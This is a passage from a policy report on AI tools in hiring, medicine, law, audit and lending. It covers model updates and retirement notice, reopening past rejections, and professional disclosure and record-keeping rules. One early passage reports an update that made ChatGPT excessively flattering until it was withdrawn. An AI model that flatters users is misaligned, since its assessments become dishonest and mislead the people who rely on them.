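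### Changes in hosted models

The behaviour of language models has changed considerably between versions, sometimes without the supplier intending it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on telling prime numbers from composite ones. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to work step by step. A vendor whose prompt relied on that instruction could have lost accuracy even if the new model was better at most other things.

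In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said its standard evaluations and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. If a similar change in tone occurred in a tool that writes assessments of job applicants, it could raise everyone's marks without changing the tool's scores on tests of factual accuracy.

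A model's behaviour can also change when the supplier doesn't intend an update. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to wrongly configured servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had failed to capture the problem users were reporting. Asking for a dated version of a model would not have protected a vendor, so the weekly test on fixed CVs is worth running even for a model that is supposed to stay the same.

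The cases show that a supplier's tests can miss something that matters to a particular customer. Suppliers have since replaced all these models, and the cases don't show how often such changes happen now.

Notice of a model's retirement is more predictable. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Microsoft promised the same for OpenAI models in general release on its Azure cloud service, and 30 days for previews. Sixty days is short when several companies have to test the replacement in turn. If the hiring vendor takes 40 days to choose and test a new model, its customers have 20 days to run their own tests. An employer partway through filling a vacancy may then have to score some applicants with one model and the rest with another. It would be fairer to score all 87 applicants again with the new model.

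### Do repeated approvals delay safety fixes?

Vendors can reasonably complain that some employers may keep using the faulty scores while the vendor documents and reassesses its repair. If each assessment costs money, the vendor also has a reason to save small fixes for one large release. The EU's definition doesn't help, because it doesn't distinguish changes that improve compliance from changes that damage it.

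The EU's exemption for tools already on the market gives vendors an incentive to avoid thorough repairs. A thorough repair could count as a substantial modification and end the exemption, while a superficial repair, or none, would preserve it.

Repairs often go wrong. Amsterdam adjusted its welfare model to remove one bias and found a different one in the pilot. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, meant to help detect attacks, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The software had nothing to do with hiring or AI models, but the mistake is relevant because CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers all at once instead of trying it on a few first.

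Delay also does less harm in hiring than the complaint implies. The employer can stop using the scores, or return to an earlier version without the fault, while the vendor tests the repair. A hospital can't always switch off a monitoring system so easily, so a plan agreed in advance is more valuable there. Recruitment vendors in the EU also assess themselves, so they don't have to wait for a regulator, though the paperwork may deter them.

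A workable compromise would let a vendor immediately release a fix that restores the tool's documented behaviour, if the vendor first compares both versions on the same cases and completes the full assessment within, say, 30 days. New data sources and new uses would still need assessment before release, because emergencies rarely require them.

### People whom the old version rejected

If the employer in the invented example runs the new version on its past rejections and finds the 35 people who would now pass, does it have a duty to reconsider them?

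The case for reconsidering the 35 applicants is that 20 of them were qualified, and the employer now has a list that includes all 20. Reading all 35 applications at 15 minutes each would take about nine hours. An employer that can find people it probably wronged with so little work has a weak excuse for not reconsidering them.

The argument against reopening past rejections is that the new version is no more accurate than the old one. It wrongly accepts 15 of the 35, and it would have refused 45 qualified people whom the old version accepted. If the vendor updates the tool every month and each update reopens past rejections, no rejection will ever be final. Reopening decisions for consistency might also seem to require withdrawing the 85 acceptances that the new version would refuse, which would be unfair to people who have already started work.

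That last point is weaker than it looks, because an employer can correct a harmful mistake without taking back a favourable one, as courts do when they reopen convictions but not acquittals. The objection about accuracy is a sound argument against accepting the 35 automatically, but not against having a person read their files.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, since superseded, would have given these applicants little help. If a person asked for a review and the tool appeared to have malfunctioned, the draft would have allowed the deployer to correct the tool and repeat the decision. If the tool could not be repaired effectively, the reviewer would have had to consider the evidence afresh. But in the draft's store-card example, the review ended once the reviewer found that the tool had worked as expected. An old version that worked as designed has not malfunctioned just because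 a newer one gives a different answer.

Criminal law has gone further where the stakes are higher. Since 2013 Texas has allowed prisoners to challenge convictions using scientific evidence that was not available at trial. They have to show that they probably would not have been convicted with that evidence, so a new method alone is not enough. Lenders, by contrast, don't normally reopen old refusals when they adopt a new credit score, but the applicant can apply again.

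The right question seems to be whether the applicant can apply again. Someone refused a loan in January can return in May and benefit from the new version. Someone denied benefits may have gone without money for months, and a new application won't recover it, so the agency should review cases where the two versions disagree. A job is usually filled by the time the vendor updates the tool. The employer should reopen rejections that it can trace to an identified fault, and for ordinary updates it should at least not carry old scores over to new vacancies. If the applicant in 34th place applies again, the new version should score the application from scratch, and the recruiter shouldn't see the earlier score of 58.

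## What professional bodies ask of doctors, lawyers, auditors and lenders

The recruiter in the hiring case needs no licence, and no professional body can discipline them for trusting a score of 58. Doctors, lawyers and auditors, however, must follow older professional rules, which apply alongside any AI statute and sometimes in place of one. Colorado's act exempts most hospitals from all its requirements except a general notice, so what their patients learn about AI depends mostly on medical guidance.

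Professional rules usually make a named person responsible, such as the doctor who signs a report, whatever part the tool played, whereas the statutes put duties on organisations. A medical board can suspend a licence, and an injured patient or client can sue for malpractice. Banks are a partial exception because their supervisors deal with the institution rather than the loan officer. Professional rules rely on ideas practitioners already know: informed consent for doctors, candour towards the court for lawyers, working papers for auditors and model validation for banks.

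### Medicine: the doctor answers, and the patient may or may not be told

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. Under the guidance, doctors are responsible for harm from the AI they use and should have a reason for following or departing from its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers, and a doctor who departs from one should record why. The guidance doesn't bind the individual boards, which set their own rules.

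The American Medical Association's November 2023 principles call for documentation and for disclosure to doctors and patients when AI directly affects care, medical decisions or the medical record. They also assign liability to whoever requires a doctor to use a tool, if the requirement prevents the doctor from reducing the risk. That would help a radiologist whose hospital has built an AI score into the reporting software.

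Hospitals have separate guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". The guidance defines neither phrase, so a hospital could follow it and tell patients very little.

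Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a more usable test in *JAMA* in 2025. Under their test, whether to tell patients about an AI tool depends on how much harm an error could do and whether the patient could act on the information. A patient can treat a chatbot's reply with caution or ask for a person, but can't do much about an alarm running in the background of an intensive care unit.

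Under guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, hospitals should handle an unsafe recommendation, a biased output or a sharp drop in performance after an update like any other patient-safety event, including a near miss. They should record it internally and share the details, without names, with an independent body that can look for patterns across hospitals. The two organizations want this reporting to stay voluntary to avoid a new regulatory burden. Voluntary reporting may not work well, because American hospitals reported few device problems when they had no duty to. Hospitals should also agree with vendors on how they will be told about model changes, because a change may call for an unplanned check. Tools close to decisions about care need checking more often than tools for paperwork.

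The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary AI certification open to any healthcare organisation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman says the certification covers an organisation's governance, not individual AI products. A patient therefore can't infer from it that the tool used to score their scan is accurate.

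California and Texas both require health providers to tell patients about some uses of AI, but only California makes an exception when a clinician has reviewed the output. Since January 2025, California health facilities and doctors' offices have had to add a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a person. They can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to review the records it creates and tell the patient they used it. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure by the date of the service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A radiologist who consults a risk score would have to disclose it in Texas but not under California's law, which covers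 only messages that AI wrote.

The threat of a lawsuit can also push doctors to agree with an AI tool. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the tool had missed it too. A radiologist who disagrees with a flag therefore takes a larger personal risk than one who accepts it, which is a bad incentive if radiologists are meant to judge independently.

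### Law: candour to clients and to judges

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's contract summaries against a sample of the contracts and found them accurate may not need to read all the rest.

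Under the opinion's version of a material-influence test, a lawyer must consult the client if an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, for example if the lawyer uses the tool to estimate the chance of winning. The lawyer must also disclose AI use to a client who asks. The lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion is advisory, and each state disciplines its own lawyers.

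Judges, too, initially wanted to know when a filing was written with AI. The Northern District of Texas requires anyone filing a brief written with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. José Arteaga, a Pennsylvania magistrate judge, wants filers to name the tool, identify the passages it produced and certify that every citation is accurate. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes similar rules from individual New York judges. Many such orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). Read literally, some might apply to an ordinary legal search engine.

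New York and Florida have since moved away from disclosure. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in effect since 1 June, states that courts should not require people to disclose AI use in the papers they submit, because their existing duties apply whichever tools they use. Courts may still adopt their own rules on AI, but the order encourages them to use a model rule, under which anyone who signs a paper written with AI certifies that they have reviewed it and that it contains no invented cases or other invented material.

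The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* makes everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Florida's approach is stricter towards judges because a companion order, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), forbids lower courts to impose their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. The justices called the local orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork they had created.

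In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes different rules for arguments and evidence. A pleading or written argument would need no declaration about AI if it names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. For a trial witness statement, the lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence. Expert witnesses could use AI if they explained how and named the tools. In a survey the Council cites, 20% of 525 expert witnesses had already used AI in that role. Transcription and spell-checking would need no declaration in any of these documents. The Council expected to publish its final report later in the year, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court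 documents* (2026).

These documents cover records and updates in much less detail. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to keep up with changes in the tools. But none of the court rules above requires a lawyer to keep the prompt or the version number, so a lawyer accused of inventing a case may be unable to show where it came from.

### Audit: what goes on the file

Auditors already have to document their work well enough for an experienced auditor to understand the basis for their report. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, applies this requirement to AI tools in *AI in audit* (2025). The document sets out in detail what the Council expects, but it isn't prescriptive.

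For an AI tool that performs part of the audit, the file should normally contain:

- what the tool does and why the team used it;
- the version of the tool and of the model;
- the data or prompts that the team entered, and any settings it changed;
- why the tool suited this audit, including how the team ensured that the input data was complete and accurate;
- how the team used the output to reach its conclusion.

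The firm can keep the rest centrally, including how it developed and tested the tool and when it approved and retired each version. If its software allows only the latest approved version, the team can leave the version number out of the file, because a reviewer can use the date of the work to find it in the central list.

In the Council's worked example, a retailer's auditors use a tool that flags unusual bookkeeping entries as possible fraud. It flags some entries because their values are uncommon for their description. The auditors find that these values are correct, which suggests that other entries with the same description, which the tool passed, may be the odd ones. They check those too and find genuine transactions recorded under the wrong description. The auditors could not have found this error by reviewing only the flagged entries, and a recruiter who reads only the top 20 files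 skips the equivalent check.

Under the Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a firm certifies a tool for a particular use and may need to certify it again if an update materially alters its performance, auditors want it for a materially different use, problems appear, the standards change, or some time has passed. When a supplier updates a tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should, under the 2025 guidance, document how it ensures that the tool is still suitable.

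The 2026 guidance also accepts a higher risk of faulty outputs if the procedure as a whole makes auditors less likely to miss a serious error in the accounts. This is sensible for a search through a million bookkeeping entries. It would be harder to defend in hiring or lending, where a gain in average accuracy doesn't compensate the person harmed by an error.

The Financial Reporting Council noted when it issued the newer guidance that the audit firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for audit quality. But a review it published in June 2025 found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. The 2025 guidance does not require firms to tell the audited company or its shareholders about their use of AI, although a firm needs permission to train or test a tool on a company's data.

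The closest American standard is a set of amendments that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted in 2024. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so auditors are first using them on 2026 accounts. They cover technology-assisted analysis in general and don't set separate requirements for generative AI.

### Lending: a new text that leaves out generative AI

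On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that American bank supervisors had relied on for managing model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which sent it to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The core of the old approach remains. Banks should normally validate a model before using it. They should check its design, compare its predictions with what later happened, keep monitoring it, and subject it to "effective challenge" by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get it changed. Colorado sets similar conditions for meaningful human review, but here the expert examines the model rather than reopening individual refusals.

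The new text is less strict than the 2011 letter. It mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for not following it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The 2011 letter called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the new text lets the frequency depend on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use first. The same principles cover models from vendors, even if the vendor withholds the code.

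A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses a language model to read payslips and a statistical scorecard to rate the applicant, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the payslip reader, even though a misread salary would distort the score. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management at banks. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on the subject but had not done so as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

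The guidance also does little for people refused a loan, whose right to reasons comes from credit law. The Federal Reserve defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so a wrongful refusal that costs the bank nothing hardly counts as model risk. Validation can also miss such refusals, because the bank rarely finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### The four fields compared

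A dash marks a question on which the guidance described above sets no specific rule.

| Field | Who must learn about the AI use, and when | What goes in the file | Who answers for an error | What happens when the tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Patients: always in Texas; in California for AI-written clinical messages that no provider reviewed; "when appropriate" under the Joint Commission's guidance | The doctor's reasons, especially for departing from a recommendation | The doctor; the medical association would shift liability to whoever made the tool compulsory | The hospital may need an unplanned performance check |
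| Law | Clients: on request, or if the output will influence a significant decision. Courts: only where a local rule requires it | — | The lawyer who signs | — (only a general duty to keep up with the technology) |
| Audit | — | Version, inputs, suitability and use of the output; the rest centrally | The firm and the engagement partner | The firm considers certifying it again |
| Lending | — (credit notices are a separate duty) | Enough about each model to understand its risks; — for generative AI | The bank | Monitoring, and new validation where the bank judges it necessary; — for generative AI |

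Lawyers have the clearest duty to tell clients and the weakest duty to keep a record, while the reverse is true of auditors. The difference makes sense because a regulator inspects audit files, whereas nobody routinely inspects a lawyer's files and a client who wants to see them has to ask.

### Does signing an output make it the professional's own?

The rules in New York and Florida rest on the assumption that a competent professional who adopts an AI output makes it their own, so nobody else needs to know that a machine produced it. The Civil Justice Council makes the same assumption about written arguments, and California's legislature makes it about medical messages.

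Defenders of this premise can point out that judges have never demanded to know which junior drafted a brief. One person signs it, and the court knows whom to punish if it is wrong. The opposing lawyer can also answer an argument without knowing where it came from. The Civil Justice Council worries that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it. The Council also expects AI to become so embedded in legal software that it will soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that disclosure can reduce trust in people even when their work is good.

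The premise works well for a lawyer who can check every citation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes up one citation in 20. A brief with 12 citations would have a 46% chance of containing at least one fake. If the lawyer looks up all 12 cases and reads the relevant passages, that chance falls almost to zero. A judge who learned that AI had found the cases would have no reason to trust them less.

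Many professionals don't check AI output. The Civil Justice Council mentions an expert witness in Minnesota who used AI to draft a report and accidentally submitted false information to the court. A disclosure rule would probably not have helped much, because someone who skips the checking may skip the disclosure too. Florida's rule targets the failure to check by making the signer vouch for the citations.

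By checking citations, even a careful lawyer can vouch only for the cases the tool found. If the tool cites 12 cases and misses a thirteenth that goes the other way, checking the 12 won't reveal the omission. To take responsibility for the research as a whole, the lawyer has to run a separate search.

A radiologist's software might give a mammogram a score of 83 out of 100. If the software marks a spot on the image, the radiologist can look at it and disagree. But some tools estimate the risk of a future cancer from patterns that no person can see, so the radiologist has nothing to compare the score with.

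Suppose such a tool examines 1,000 women, of whom 10 will develop cancer. It gives high scores to 9 of those 10 and to 90 of the other 990. A woman with a high score therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of developing cancer, and the radiologist can't tell the 9 from the 90. After looking at how the tool performed in tests, the radiologist can still take responsibility for offering all 99 an extra scan. But the radiologist is judging the tool's record, whereas the lawyer has confirmed that each particular case exists.

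The way doctors use blood tests, which they can't re-derive either, is a good argument for recording the software's score. A laboratory result appears in the patient's notes under the name of the test, so another doctor can repeat it, and the hospital can find the patients if the machine turns out to have been faulty that week. Nobody can do either if the radiologist's report contains only the word "suspicious". A surgeon who later runs the same software might also take the second high score as independent confirmation of the first.

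It is less clear whether to tell the patient as well. The bar association's standard for telling clients, that an output will influence a significant decision, would work well in medicine. A woman who knows that a score is the only reason for her extra scan can ask how well the tool performs for women of her age, or ask for a second reading. Patients would gain little from being told about every tool that sharpened an image.

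The premise fails for a different reason in witness evidence, where the court wants the witness's own account. A lawyer could confirm every fact in an AI-written statement with the witness, but the polished wording would still hide how sure the witness sounded. Lawyers cause the same problem when they rewrite statements by hand, so English rules already require the witness's own words where practicable.

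The Financial Reporting Council comes closest to a rule that covers all these cases. Auditors who use a language model for research may document less about the tool if they check all its outputs against the cited sources, because the checking makes the tool's involvement less relevant. Requiring checks against sources is better than requiring competence or a signature, and stricter than California's exemption for messages that a provider has read and reviewed, since a doctor can read and approve a fluent message without looking up the test result it describes.

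By that standard, a recruiter can take responsibility for a rejection after reading the file and checking the tool's extracted facts against the diploma. The recruiter in the hiring case did not do this for the 67 applicants below 20th place. Even if recruiters had a licence to lose, a signature on the rejection of the applicant in 34th place would show who was responsible, but it would not mean the recruiter had read the diploma.
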